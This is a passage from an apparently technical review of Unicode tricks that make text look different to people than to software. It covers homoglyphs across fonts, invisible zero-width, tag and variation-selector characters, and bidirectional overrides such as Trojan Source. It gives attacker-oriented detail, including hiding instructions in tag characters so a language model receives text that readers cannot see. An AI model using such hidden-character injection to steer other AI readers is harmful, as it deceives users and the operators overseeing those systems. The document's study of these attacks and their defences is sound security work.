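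All of these scores come from macOS. The project has not yet covered common fonts from other systems, such as Segoe UI on Windows or Roboto on Android.

Whisper Security's *Whisper visual-confusables (v1.0)* (2026) is a dataset about browser address bars, where a lookalike letter can send somebody to the wrong website. It takes candidates from the confusables list and draws them with the fonts and text software of three platforms: Chrome on Android with Roboto and Noto, Safari on Apple devices with San Francisco, and Edge on Windows with Segoe UI. Of the 2,402 pairs that collide on at least one platform, 400 (about one in six) collide on all three.

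Some of the 2,402 pairs differ visibly, although Whisper Security introduces them as pairs that render to the same pixels. The dataset's stricter grade is for pairs that are nearly identical, and its looser grade is for pairs that would fool someone reading quickly at the size of an address bar. The evidence for the looser grade is a set of image scores, even though the grade is defined by what readers would notice.

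The platforms may disagree for several reasons besides the shapes of the letters. A tiny difference can make a pair whose score is close to a cut-off pass on one platform and fail on another. Font coverage probably matters too, since Noto has glyphs for many scripts and a pair can't collide where the font lacks one of its characters. Even so, an attacker who tests a homoglyph only in Chrome on an Android phone learns little about what a Windows user will see in Edge.

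### One pair in eight fonts

The Greek letter rho (ρ) resembles a Latin p, with a vertical stroke and a bowl on the right. paultendo scored the pair's similarity in eight fonts and got very different results.

| Font | Design | SSIM, ρ against p |
|---|---|---|
| Copperplate | small capitals in place of lower case | 1.00 |
| Verdana | sans-serif | 0.97 |
| Menlo | sans-serif, fixed width | 0.97 |
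| Arial | sans-serif | 0.91 |
| Tahoma | sans-serif | 0.78 |
| Georgia | serif | 0.55 |
| Courier New | serif, fixed width | 0.49 |
| Zapfino | calligraphic | 0.17 |

The perfect score in Copperplate is probably because the font draws lower-case letters as small capitals, and a capital rho, Ρ, has the same form as a capital P. In the other seven fonts, even Verdana, the two lower-case letters differ. Somebody reading an email in Arial might well miss the difference, but the pair fails the same-picture condition in that font.

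paultendo attributes the low score in Courier New to its fixed-width design, which adds serifs and changes the letters' proportions. The serifs are the likelier cause, because Menlo also has a fixed width and scores 0.97. In a serif font, a p usually stands on a small horizontal foot and a rho doesn't. But the broad type of font isn't a reliable guide either. Tahoma and Verdana are closely related designs, and their scores are 0.78 and 0.97.

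The eight scores average 0.73, just above the project's threshold, but that average hides the differences between fonts. paultendo labels the pair dangerous in the first five fonts and safe in the last three. Those labels help a programmer decide which characters to block in an app with a fixed font. They don't show whether an attacker could use the letter unnoticed, since a careful reader may spot the difference at 0.78 and a hurried one may miss it at 0.55.

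### Why fonts disagree

Two characters look identical if the font's designer uses one drawing for both. Nemecek and colleagues found that fonts do this mainly across Latin, Cyrillic and Greek, which explains why swaps between alphabets were so much harder to hide in Bengali and Arabic. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek share many letter shapes for historical reasons, and their capitals share more than their small letters do, especially between Greek and Latin. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of capital A, which looks the same in all three. The small Greek alpha, α, is easy to tell from an a in most fonts. A study that includes many capitals can therefore report more matches than one that tests only small letters.

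Struppek and colleagues also used much looser homoglyphs. They replaced an o with similar round characters from the Korean, Oriya and Arabic scripts to change the pictures an image generator produced. They concede that the likeness depends heavily on the font and that minor differences show in a direct comparison, but argue that people rarely get to make one. In the terms of *Bad Characters*, they rely on the change going unnoticed.

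Programs often draw characters like these in a second, fallback font. Large studies also have to mix fonts, because no single font covers every character. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) combined Google's Noto fonts with the default fonts of Windows and macOS, but together they covered only 116,294 of the 143,859 characters then in Unicode.

Researchers deal with this in different ways, and each affects the results. Nemecek and colleagues fixed the order in which their software tried the fonts, so some of their distances reflect that order more than any real device. The confusable-vision project scored whatever font macOS supplied, and in its search for unlisted lookalikes it also looked for the Latin font that made the best match. Of the 20 highest-scoring pairs, 16 combine characters from two different fonts. For example, the Nabataean letter kaph in a Noto font scores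 0.986 against an l in Skia, a font that comes with macOS. A reader would see that match only in Skia, on a machine that falls back to that Noto font.

Sometimes no font on the machine has the character, and the reader sees a box instead. Nemecek and colleagues used a set of fonts to represent a typical reader. In English, a quarter of the information that substitutions could carry depended on characters that those fonts couldn't draw, mostly styled symbols. In Bengali the share was 42%, mainly because many of its lookalikes belong to Tirhuta, a related script that the fonts did not include. On the Mac that paultendo used, only 12,555 of the 23,317 characters in the search had a glyph in any installed font. An attacker who picks characters from a table without checking the reader's fonts could easily produce boxes instead of lookalikes.

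Italics also change which letters look alike. In most italic fonts, Cyrillic т looks like a Latin m, although the upright letter looks like a small capital T. Italic п looks like n, and italic и looks like u. A substitution chosen in one style may therefore become obvious in the other, for instance when a program displays quotations in italics. Serbian italics also differ from Russian ones in п, т and some other letters. Some fonts contain both sets, and the document's declared language determines which one appears. None of the three projects reports separate results for italics.

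Even a perfect copy of a letter can change the spacing around it. Fonts move certain pairs of letters closer together, which is called kerning, and this adjustment may be lost where the script changes. Capital V and A are a typical pair, because their slopes would otherwise leave a wide gap. If a font moves them together by 8% of the type size and a Cyrillic A cancels the adjustment, the gap grows by just over one pixel in 16-pixel text and almost four pixels in a 48-pixel headline. Many pairs of lowercase letters have little or no kerning, so the spacing often won't change. Measurements of isolated letters can't detect these changes in spacing, and they can also miss differences in Arabic. Nemecek and colleagues found very close matches for Arabic letters drawn alone, but warn that many of these would not match a letter joined to its neighbours inside a word.

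### The five Cyrillic letters

The Cyrillic letters а, е, о, р and с usually do look the same as Latin a, e, o, p and c. Four of them appear in the Unicode Consortium's example "scope", which a person can spell entirely in Cyrillic as "ѕсоре". From outline comparisons, paultendo reports that Cyrillic о has the same outline as Latin o in most fonts, and that Cyrillic а has the same outline as Latin a in most sans-serif fonts. Designers have the same reason to reuse a drawing for е, р and с, because these letters have the same basic form in both alphabets. Their italic forms normally match too.

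The result of 19% to 52% for letter twins hardly applies to these five letters. Nemecek and colleagues selected their pairs by name, and Unicode names the Cyrillic letters е, р and с "ie", "er" and "es" after their sounds, so three of the five seem to fall outside the sample. The definition also seems to admit less familiar pairs, such as the Greek and Cyrillic letters called psi, which a designer has less reason to draw alike. A font could match only 4 of the 21 twins and still draw all five of the well-known letters exactly like their Latin counterparts.

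Even if one accepts the scores, the 3.5% from confusable-vision is also compatible with this, because it covers Unicode's whole list and is weak evidence about the closest pairs. The list includes many calligraphic and mathematical letters that few people would mistake for ordinary text, and five very close pairs among 1,418 make up only about a third of one percent.

An attacker may need only the best entries. The letters a, e, o, p and c make up about a third of ordinary English text, so almost any sentence has several places to make a swap. An attacker who swaps only these five letters, and knows that the reader has a font such as Arial or Tahoma, has a good chance of producing substitutes with exactly the same pixels as the originals. Attacks in the literature are usually less selective, which helps explain why some substitutes in *Bad Characters* looked different even in its own reference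 font.

Even the best homoglyph pairs are not identical in every font. The outlines of Latin o and Cyrillic о differ slightly in Helvetica, one of the most widely used typefaces. The difference is probably too small to matter in an email, but it might change a few pixels on a poster.

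## Do invisible characters stay invisible?

Inserting an invisible character leaves the original letters in the same font and order, and the added character should not show, so an attacker doesn't need to find two letters with the same outline. This often works in ordinary English text. But most of Unicode's several hundred invisible characters have a function, such as marking where a line may break or preventing two Arabic letters from joining, so they can change how the surrounding text looks even when they aren't visible themselves. Some programs also display them on purpose.

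### The rules for drawing nothing

A program that doesn't support the zero-width joiner shouldn't show the box used for missing letters, because even a program that fully supports the joiner draws nothing for it. The Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines*, a chapter of the standard written for programmers, therefore puts such characters in a class called default-ignorable and says that a program should not display the ones it doesn't support. The Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters*, a Q&A page, adds that these unsupported characters should take up no width.

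The class contains the zero-width space, the joiners, the soft hyphen, the bidirectional controls and the variation selectors, which specify a particular form of the character before them. It also contains a few letters that look blank, such as the Hangul fillers used in Korean. The Consortium reserved some code points in the class that have no character yet, so that today's programs will ignore invisible characters added later.

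The class doesn't include backspace or the other control characters. If a program neither acts on nor displays one of them, the Unicode Consortium recommends showing a visible substitute for security reasons. The class also excludes a few format characters, the category that includes the joiners. For example, it excludes the controls for arranging Egyptian hieroglyphs because a reader could easily misread the text if they vanished.

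The Consortium states that these recommendations do not bind programmers. It explicitly allows a "Show Hidden" mode that gives invisible characters a visible mark. Fonts made for such a mode contain glyphs for these characters, often a dashed box with an abbreviation inside. If a font will be used on a system that does not handle invisible characters specially, the Consortium advises the designer to include a blank glyph of zero width. A reader might therefore see nothing because the software hid the character or because the font supplied a blank. A program that relies on the font to hide the character will show whatever glyph the font contains.

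HarfBuzz, the open-source shaping engine, hides default-ignorable characters by default, replacing each one with the font's space glyph at zero width. An application can instead configure HarfBuzz to delete them from the output or to keep the font's own glyphs for them. If it keeps the font's glyphs, and the glyph for the zero-width space is a labelled box, the box will be visible.

Browser developers have had to make similar decisions. In an old bug report, Mozilla developers discussed which characters their browser should leave blank when it had no usable glyph, because it was drawing question marks instead. In June 2014 a co-editor of CSS Text, the W3C specification for text on web pages, asked for advice on Unicode's mailing list under the title *Characters that should be displayed?* Under the draft at the time, browsers were to ignore most control characters, as all major browsers did,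 but someone had asked for visible glyphs. One person replied that a visible mark is mostly useless to readers, who can't repair the page, and that developer tools should reveal the problem instead.

That argument makes sense if the character is a mistake, but if somebody put it there to deceive, the reader needs the mark more than anyone. W3C later changed the rule, and CSS Text now requires a visible glyph for control characters other than tabs and line endings. It still requires browsers to ignore default-ignorable characters that they don't support. So a browser should hide a zero-width space but show a stray backspace.

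### One Latin word

An invisible character is most obvious when a program displays it as a box or a code. Vim, a text editor that many programmers run inside a terminal, displays a zero-width space as `<200b>`, so the altered word "fool" from *Bad Characters* appears as `fo<200b>ol`. The change is easy to see in Vim, but few people read email or product reviews there.

Most other effects are subtler. Suppose an attacker stores "office" with a zero-width space between the second f and the i, and the font normally joins "ffi" into one glyph. A shaping engine that skips the zero-width space when matching the sequence will still draw the joined glyph, but one that counts it will find no match and draw separate letters, or join only the two f's. Kerning can also fail if the engine no longer treats the f and i as adjacent. In a font with no "ffi" ligature and no kerning between f and i, the zero-width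 space has neither effect.

In a narrow column, one line may end with "off" and the next begin with "ice", with no hyphen between them. The attacker can't easily prevent this, since the reader controls the window width and font size.

Someone who edits the text has more chances to find the character. After the second f in "office", one press of the arrow key may not visibly move the cursor, and pressing backspace may delete nothing visible. A zero-width space also separates words, so a double-click may select only "off". Whether a spelling checker reveals the character depends partly on where it splits the word. A checker that divides the text at the zero-width space will find "off" and "ice", both correctly spelled, and underline neither. It would treat the altered "fool" as "fo" and "ol", and would probably underline both.

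A different invisible character would avoid some of these effects and cause others. The table shows how four common ones should behave inside a word under Unicode's rules. The last column applies to programs that move the cursor by what Unicode defines as a single character to a reader. Under that definition, some code points count as part of the letter before them.

| Character | Joined letters | Line breaks | Own cursor stop |
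|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space, U+200B | no effect | allows one | yes |
| Word joiner, U+2060 | no effect | forbids one | yes |
| Zero-width non-joiner, U+200C | separates them | no effect | no |
| Zero-width joiner, U+200D | can join them | no effect | no |

For an English word, the word joiner looks like an attacker's safest choice if the victim will only read the text. It forbids a line break, but software doesn't normally break lines inside English words, so it usually changes nothing there. It also isn't supposed to affect ligatures. Boucher and colleagues used the other three characters in their experiments. The non-joiner suits an attacker who expects the victim to edit the text, if the word has no ligature to break.

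The soft hyphen, U+00AD, is riskier. It is also default-ignorable and stays hidden in the middle of a line, but if the line breaks there, the program draws a hyphen. The same altered message could look normal on a laptop and show an odd hyphen on a phone.

Whether an invisible character affects the display also depends on its position. The é of "café" may be stored as a plain e followed by a combining accent. The Unicode Consortium warns that a zero-width space or word joiner between the two breaks the sequence, and the program may then draw the accent over a dotted circle. Similarly, some programs turn digits on either side of a special slash, U+2044, into a small numerator and denominator, and an invisible character among the digits can disrupt this formatting. The Consortium does not require programs to tolerate invisible characters in every position. An attack tool that chooses positions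 at random will rarely break such a sequence in English, but it could do so often in a text that stores many accents separately.

### One Arabic word

Arabic letters change shape depending on the letters next to them. The word بيت, "house", is made up of the letters beh, yeh and teh, all joined together. At the start of the word, beh is a short upright tooth with a dot below it. On its own, it is a wide, shallow bowl with the same dot.

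If an attacker puts a zero-width non-joiner after the beh, the program separates the letters, which is the character's purpose. The beh opens out into a bowl, a gap follows it, and the yeh takes the shape it has at the start of a word. A person who reads Arabic could hardly miss the change. A zero-width space or a word joiner in the same place should leave the word intact, because the Unicode Consortium says programs should ignore both when joining letters.

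Nemecek and colleagues tested whether programs follow this rule in their study of watermarks made from homoglyphs and invisible characters. Arabic words stayed joined under OpenType shaping, the most common kind, and in CoreText, Apple's own engine. But when HarfBuzz shaped fonts that use Apple Advanced Typography (AAT), an older Apple system in which the font carries its own rules for joining letters, the words broke in every AAT font they tried.

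The break came from the combination of the font and HarfBuzz. CoreText kept the words joined in the same font, and HarfBuzz alone was not the cause because it also does OpenType shaping. Two applications on one Mac could therefore show the same message in the same font, with a word whole in one and broken in the other. The researchers used HarfBuzz through the image library Pillow, so they did not show which everyday applications are affected.

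They expressed the loss in bits. A watermark can leave the gap between two letters empty or fill it with one of four invisible characters, which gives five choices, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per gap. In Arabic, they ruled out the joiner and the non-joiner from the start because both affect how letters connect. That leaves three choices, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. With HarfBuzz and an AAT font, the other two characters also break words, so the only safe choice is an empty gap, which carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An attacker couldn't safely insert any of the four characters between joined letters either.

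Scripts such as Devanagari, used for Hindi, often merge neighbouring consonants into one compound shape, and the joiner and non-joiner influence whether that happens. Nemecek and colleagues excluded both characters from these scripts too.

Their results are less complete for other languages. Of the 320 combinations of language, shaping engine and invisible character, they measured 142, set 32 by rule, and assumed that the remaining 146 (46%) were safe. Many of those assumptions are probably right, because most alphabets don't join their letters as Arabic does. But under Unicode's rule, the Arabic words should have been joined in all the tests, and this was not the case in one engine.

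Some languages use invisible characters in ordinary writing. The sample of 1,012 Persian sentences that Nemecek and colleagues used already contained 1,739 non-joiners, because Persian spelling uses them to separate parts of a word. Khmer, which doesn't put spaces between words, uses zero-width spaces to mark where words end. Text in 22 of the study's 40 languages already contained at least one of the four characters. A non-joiner in a Persian message is therefore no sign of an attack, and an extra one might pass for a spelling mistake.

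### A test of 235 characters

In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) use invisible characters for a different purpose. They hide patterns of them in documents. If a company trains a language model on those documents, the model may reproduce the patterns, which gives the documents' author evidence of the training. The method must leave the visible text exactly as the author wrote it, so the researchers needed to know which characters don't show.

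Researchers displayed each of the 235 characters in Unicode's control and format categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file (a plain-text format for tables). They rejected 105 characters, or 45%, because they had a visible effect in at least one of the three. Some drew a glyph, such as the Arabic number sign (U+0600), and others changed the layout, such as the right-to-left override. The remaining 130 were invisible in all three.

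We can infer little from the share about the best-known zero-width characters, because the sample also included characters that should be visible, such as the number sign. But it does show that nobody should pick characters from these categories without looking at them. Li and colleagues warn that some of the remaining 130 may produce glyphs or gaps in certain browsers or editors. One of the 130 was the left-to-right override, U+202D, which has no effect on an English sentence, since English already runs from left to right, but could rearrange a Hebrew one. Li and colleagues later removed it and eight other bidirectional characters from their marking system, leaving 121.

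The test also covers few rendering environments. Li and colleagues do not name the terminal, fonts or programs they used to open the two files, so another researcher couldn't repeat the test exactly.

The terminal result is particularly hard to generalise because it depends on the program running in the terminal as well as the terminal itself. A terminal arranges text in a grid of equal cells, and the program calculates how many cells each line will fill. If the terminal gives a zero-width character a cell and the program counts none, or the other way round, everything after it on the line can appear in the wrong column. The program also determines what text the terminal receives, so printing a file directly may show nothing where the zero-width space is, while opening the same file in Vim, in the same terminal, shows the code label.

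### Selectors, tags and fillers

Li and colleagues' test left out some characters that attackers also use, because Unicode puts them in other categories. It classifies variation selectors as combining marks and Hangul fillers as letters.

The heart symbol U+2764 can appear as a plain black shape or as a red emoji, depending on the variation selector that follows. Unicode publishes lists of the permitted pairs, and a selector has no effect in any other pair. No list includes an ordinary Latin a, so a selector after that letter should be invisible. A selector after a digit may be visible, because Unicode lists some of those pairs. For example, the digit zero followed by U+FE00 is listed as a zero with a short diagonal stroke, and a font that supports the pair will draw the stroke. An attacker who inserts U+FE00 after the zero in "account 1230" could end up with a visibly different last digit.

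There are 256 numbered variation selectors, enough to represent each possible value of a byte, so a program can hide any file in a text as a series of selectors. This technique is more useful for smuggling data or instructions than for perturbing a single word.

Tag characters are even more convenient for hiding sentences, because there is an invisible tag for every printable ASCII character, including letters, digits and common punctuation. Their main legitimate use today is in flag emoji. The Scottish flag emoji is a black flag followed by tags that spell a code for the country. A phone without that flag shows only the black one. Outside an emoji, tags should be invisible, so a reader can see an ordinary sentence while a language model receives an extra instruction written in tags after it.

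The Hangul filler, U+3164, is harder to hide inside a word. It stands in for a missing part of a Korean syllable. The Unicode Consortium wants programs that don't support fillers to give them no width, but many fonts do support this one and draw it as a blank about as wide as a Korean letter. In such a font, "fool" with a filler in the middle would look like two words. The filler is easier to hide where a reader expects a blank, or at the end of a line. Unicode classes it as a letter, so JavaScript accepts it as a variable name, and a program can contain a variable that looks like empty space.

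### Programs that now reveal hidden characters

Some programmers' tools no longer follow the default of showing nothing for invisible characters. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, has highlighted them in source code by default since late 2021. In May 2025 GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. Both had already added warnings about bidirectional controls.

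These changes have weakened the claim of imperceptibility for source code since *Bad Characters* appeared in 2021. Researchers who hide zero-width characters in a program and assume that developers won't see them have to specify which editor the developers use. The changes do little for people reading emails, web pages or comment threads, where a warning about every joiner would also flag ordinary Persian text and many emoji.

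A proposal for the Unicode Standard itself would go further. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) responded to other organisations' plans to hide information about a text in variation selectors. They proposed that programs display "misplaced" default-ignorable characters, those with no reasonable interpretation where they stand, as a missing glyph, normally a box, so that the user knows they are there. They mention spoofing and prompt injection (planting hostile instructions in text that an AI system will read).

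The criteria for a misplaced character are specific:

- a variation selector with no suitable character directly before it, which includes the second of two in a row
- a tag character outside a valid emoji sequence
- a Hangul filler that isn't next to another Hangul character
- in most cases, a default-ignorable character that repeats the one before it, such as a second zero-width joiner
- a default-ignorable code point that has no character yet, or a character that Unicode has deprecated

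The remaining criteria deal with musical notation, shorthand and a character that controls how marks combine.

This would expose a sentence written in tag characters or a file stored as a long series of variation selectors, but it would do much less against the perturbations in *Bad Characters*. A single zero-width space in the middle of "fool" meets none of the criteria, and neither does a single variation selector after a Latin letter. Freytag and colleagues treat that letter and selector as a pair with no assigned meaning, which a program should draw as the plain letter in case a later version of Unicode assigns one. An attacker could insert one invisible character in each gap between letters without meeting the criteria.

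The proposal was meant for Unicode 18.0. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* page, which gives a planned release date of 15 September 2026, lists revised text on variation sequences and related changes to the section on security. It does not mention the advice to display misplaced characters as missing glyphs. Even a formal rule would take effect only as the makers of browsers, phones and editors updated their software, and older versions would still hide the characters.

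### Characters that never reach the screen

Software can also remove an invisible character before displaying the text. The text then looks normal, but the attack has failed because the model doesn't receive the character either. A researcher who pastes an altered sentence into a browser to check its appearance and sees nothing odd may therefore be looking at the original sentence.

In PDF files, the font affects how many invisible characters survive, although it should hardly matter for characters with no shape. Li and colleagues put their 130 characters into a PDF made with a common Python library. With the font DejaVu Sans, only 20 stayed invisible and could also be recovered from the file by a program. With Helvetica, only 2 did. The PDF viewer also made a difference. When they copied the text by hand, Evince and Gmail's viewer returned all 20 characters, Chrome 19, Acrobat Reader 6 and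 Firefox none. This fits Boucher's warning that some viewers drop the hidden characters in the title of *Bad Characters*.

Websites preserved the characters far better. Li and colleagues posted text containing them on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and recovered all 130 from each site by copying and pasting. Many of the characters appeared as escape codes in the source code of the Reddit and LinkedIn pages, but a browser turns these codes back into the characters.

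Nemecek and colleagues instead assumed that copying and pasting removes every zero-width character. They call this the pessimistic case and acknowledge that some tools keep these characters. The assumption was too pessimistic for the four sites that Li and colleagues tried.

*Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) cites the developer of a program that hides messages in text, who found that only the zero-width joiner and non-joiner remained usable after various platforms had blocked the rest. Platforms would have trouble banning these two, since Persian needs the non-joiner and many emoji need the joiner. The report is second-hand and concerns different platforms, so it doesn't contradict the test of the four websites, but it suggests that an attacker should check each site separately. An earlier paper, *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (Dilworth,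 2025), describes zero-width characters as imperceptible "when properly rendered" and lists their removal by other software among the method's drawbacks.

A character's position in a word can affect whether it survives, because programs often trim unwanted characters from the beginning and end of text. Dilworth therefore inserts each zero-width character after the first letter of a word, where simple trimming doesn't remove it.

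Some software removes invisible characters for reasons unrelated to security. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) prepared the text of 983,003 digitised volumes from Harvard Library for computer analysis. The software that had read the scanned pages inserted zero-width spaces inconsistently, and the researchers deleted them all as noise, which they describe as common practice. If a model's training or test text passed through such a filter, the filter would also remove any zero-width spaces added as an attack, but it would leave word joiners in place.

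Invisible characters can also disappear when text passes through a chatbot. Li and colleagues placed each of the 130 characters between an A and a B and asked three chatbots to repeat the text. DeepSeek repeated them all. ChatGPT returned 32 when the researchers entered the text directly and 33 when they uploaded it as a file. Unicode has 97 tag characters, the same number that went missing in the file test, so ChatGPT may have been filtering out the tags, although the match could be a coincidence. Mistral's Le Chat repeated all 130 when the text was entered directly, but when it was uploaded as a file, Le Chat returned the characters' escape codes, which are short strings of visible letters and digits.

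## Do reordering and deletion controls display as the attacker intends?

Bidirectional and deletion controls fool a reader only if the program carries them out by moving or removing characters, whereas a zero-width space stays hidden if the program simply draws nothing for it. Boucher and colleagues described both kinds of control as independent of fonts. Reordering works in most web browsers, but in a 2021 survey it failed in about half of the code editor setups, and several terminals discard the bidirectional controls. Deletions are unlikely to work outside terminals.

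### How software decides the order

The Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, set out in an annex to the Unicode standard (Unicode Consortium, 2025), relies on each character's default direction. Letters are strong characters, whether they run left to right or right to left. Digits are weak. They keep their left-to-right order inside a Hebrew sentence but can't set the direction of a paragraph. Spaces and most punctuation are neutral and usually follow their neighbours.

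The algorithm handles one paragraph at a time. Unless the application sets the paragraph's direction, the first strong character determines it, and a paragraph with no strong characters runs left to right. Each character then gets an embedding level, which is even for left-to-right text and odd for right-to-left text. In an English paragraph, the English is at level 0, a Hebrew quotation is at level 1, and a number inside the quotation is at level 2.

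After breaking the paragraph into lines, the software reverses parts of each line. It works down from the highest level to the lowest odd one, at each step reversing every unbroken run of characters at that level or above. It therefore reverses the Hebrew letters once, so they run from right to left, and the number twice, which puts its digits back in reading order.

Bidirectional controls change the levels. An embedding gives a stretch of text, such as an English title in an Arabic sentence, its own direction. An isolate does the same but also stops that stretch from affecting the order of the text around it. Neither changes the default direction of the characters inside, but an override does. After a right-to-left override, the software treats every character as right-to-left, including Latin letters and digits, until it reaches a closing control or the end of the paragraph.

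Here is how the algorithm processes the right-to-left override, U+202E, followed by the digits 4321:

1. The string has no strong character, so the paragraph runs left to right, at level 0.
2. The override raises the text after it to the next odd level, 1, and turns each digit into a right-to-left character.
3. The digits no longer count as a number, so the rule that would lift a number to level 2 does not apply.
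4. Level 1 is both the highest level and the lowest odd one, so the software reverses the digits once, and 4321 appears as 1234.

Only the override has this effect. The other right-to-left controls leave the digits as digits, and the second reversal cancels the first.

| Control before 4321 | Level of the digits | Reversals | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4321 |
| Right-to-left embedding, U+202B | 2 | 2 | 4321 |
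| Right-to-left isolate, U+2067 | 2 | 2 | 4321 |
| Right-to-left override, U+202E | 1 | 1 | 1234 |

In *Trojan Source*, a study of deceptive program code released in 2021 and published at a conference in 2023, Boucher and Anderson write that the letters abc inside a right-to-left isolate will appear as cba. Under the Unicode Consortium's rules, they should still appear as abc, for the same reason as the digits. Another of their examples does follow the rules. If abc and def each sit in a left-to-right isolate, and a right-to-left isolate encloses both, def appears before abc. An attacker can nest isolates this way to move whole blocks of text without spelling any of them backwards.

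### What else the reader might see

Programs do not all apply the override. With the bank-transfer sentence from *Bad Characters*, the reader could see any of these:

| Program's treatment of the override | Display |
|---|---|
| Applies it | Send money to account 1234 |
| Discards it | Send money to account 4321 |
| Applies it and adds a marker | Send money to account [RLO]1234 |
| Shows a code instead of applying it | Send money to account <202e>4321 |

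If the program discards the override, the reader sees the same account number that the model receives, so the attack fails and nothing on the screen looks odd. Such a program may still conform to the standard, because the Unicode Consortium does not require systems to support any particular bidirectional control.

Even in a program that applies the override, the attacker has to place the controls carefully. In the *Bad Characters* example, the digits come at the end of the sentence. If a full stop followed them, the override would move it too, and the reader would see "account .1234". If "by Friday" followed them, the line would end in "yadirF yb 1234". The attacker can prevent this by putting the closing control, U+202C, straight after the digits.

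Paragraph direction can also expose the change. A website for Hebrew readers may set all its paragraphs to run right to left. The original English sentence would still read normally there, but under the algorithm's rules the altered one would appear as "1234 Send money to account". An attacker who had tested the sentence only on an English page wouldn't see this difference.

Line breaks cause a different problem, because the software reverses the text after breaking it into lines. Suppose the attacker stores "Send money", then an override and "4321 tnuocca ot". On a wide screen the reader sees "Send money to account 1234". If the line breaks after the digits, the first line reads "Send money 1234" and the second "to account". Line breaks depend partly on the width of the letters, so the font can affect the result. A reversed number is much safer for the attacker than a reversed phrase, since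 software doesn't normally break a line inside a number.

In right-to-left text, software also mirrors brackets, so that an opening bracket still faces the words it encloses. It does the same to < and >, which Boucher and Anderson consider especially dangerous in program code, where programmers use these signs to compare two numbers.

### The 2021 survey of editors and websites

Boucher and Anderson wanted to get harmful code past a human reviewer. They put the controls inside comments and quoted strings, where most programming languages allow any character. In one of their Python programs, the code appears to subtract 50 from Alice's balance of 100. When the program runs, the balance stays at 100, because the word "return", which appears to be part of a comment, is a command that ends the function early.

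In October 2021, Boucher and Anderson opened their examples in ten code editors and on three websites that host code, using Windows 10, macOS Big Sur and Ubuntu 20.04. Not every editor runs on every system, so there were 25 combinations. The reordered code looked as the attacker intends in 12 of them. Visual Studio Code and Atom displayed it that way on all three systems. Sublime Text didn't act on the controls, and IntelliJ and Notepad++ made them visible. Vim showed their code points on macOS and Ubuntu. For Vim, Eclipse and Visual Studio on Windows, Boucher and Anderson say only that the result was "mangled".

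GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab all showed the deceptive version in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, but in Safari the text came out in the wrong order. The Safari result may not apply to the bank-transfer sentence. Moving blocks of code takes several nested controls, and a browser could mishandle those and still reverse four digits correctly.

The survey also included a homoglyph, a Cyrillic Н in place of the Latin H in the name "sayHello". It displayed as intended in 23 of the 25 editor combinations and in every browser. Boucher and colleagues had called homoglyphs font-specific, yet this one worked in more places than the kind of perturbation they had called font-independent. A perturbation that doesn't depend on the font can therefore still display unreliably, though a single pair of very similar capitals is little evidence about homoglyphs in general.

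Emacs provides a test of the font claim because a copy of the project's notes on ecosyste.ms lists the same version, 27.2, for Windows, Ubuntu and macOS. The attack worked on Windows and Ubuntu, but on macOS the editor displayed underscores. According to the Emacs manual page *Bidirectional Editing*, the editor has its own facilities for text in two directions, so the same version should order characters the same way on every system. The underscores therefore probably came from how each system drew the controls, perhaps because of the font. The order of the characters can be independent of the font even when the appearance of the text depends on it.

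### Warnings, and a different way to order code

Before publishing, Boucher and Anderson reported the problem to 19 companies and organisations, nine of which committed to a fix. GitHub and Bitbucket began showing bidirectional controls as code points. GitLab and Visual Studio Code began marking both the controls and possible homoglyphs, and Emacs began highlighting suspicious uses. The Rust compiler now stops with an error, and the C compiler GCC gives a warning. The Java team declined to change the language because it regarded the display as a matter for editors.

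With its *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021), GitHub also introduced a notice on affected files advising people to open them in an editor that reveals the controls. GitHub (2025) repeated the advice when it extended its warnings to other hidden characters. Atlassian describes a similar feature in Bitbucket, Jira and Confluence, which highlight the characters and display an explanation of the danger when someone hovers over them.

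A reviewer may still see the text in the attacker's order alongside these warnings. How closely reviewers heed a warning depends partly on how often it appears for harmless reasons. GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from 2021 for unclosed bidirectional controls in comments and strings, and found them in 7,444. Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of these to be false alarms, such as malformed strings in right-to-left languages.

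As a more thorough remedy, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) recommends that editors divide each line of code into its grammatical parts, such as names, operators and the contents of a comment, and keep those parts in a fixed order. The editor then applies the bidirectional algorithm separately inside each part. An override in a comment can still scramble the comment, but it can't move anything past the comment's edge. According to the Consortium, Visual Studio Code has worked this way since version 1.66, with a small difference in how it treats comments. Boucher and Anderson report in an appendix to their paper that version 1.61 displays the deceptive code.

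This ordering would not stop the bank-transfer attack. The whole sentence could be one quoted string, which the Consortium treats as a single part, so the algorithm would still show its last digits as 1234. The reader would have to rely on the editor to highlight the override.

The Consortium also advises text editors that mark a control character to keep applying its effect. Otherwise, in its example, an Arabic sentence saying that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google would appear to say that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. This advice is sensible for people who write in Arabic, but Vim's treatment is more useful for checking what a model will receive, because Vim shows the control's code and leaves the digits as 4321.

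Outside programming, attackers have used overrides to disguise file names. If a file's name is "report" followed by an override and "cod.exe", a file manager that applies the control shows "reportexe.doc", so a program looks like a document. Boucher and Anderson cite reports of malware that spread by email in this way. Overrides seem harder to send by text message. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* excluded reordering because the messaging app corrupted an override while the message was being composed.

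### Terminals

Terminals vary widely in their support for right-to-left text. Most of those without it display characters from left to right in stored order, so an override can't reverse the digits, although it may still appear as a visible mark.

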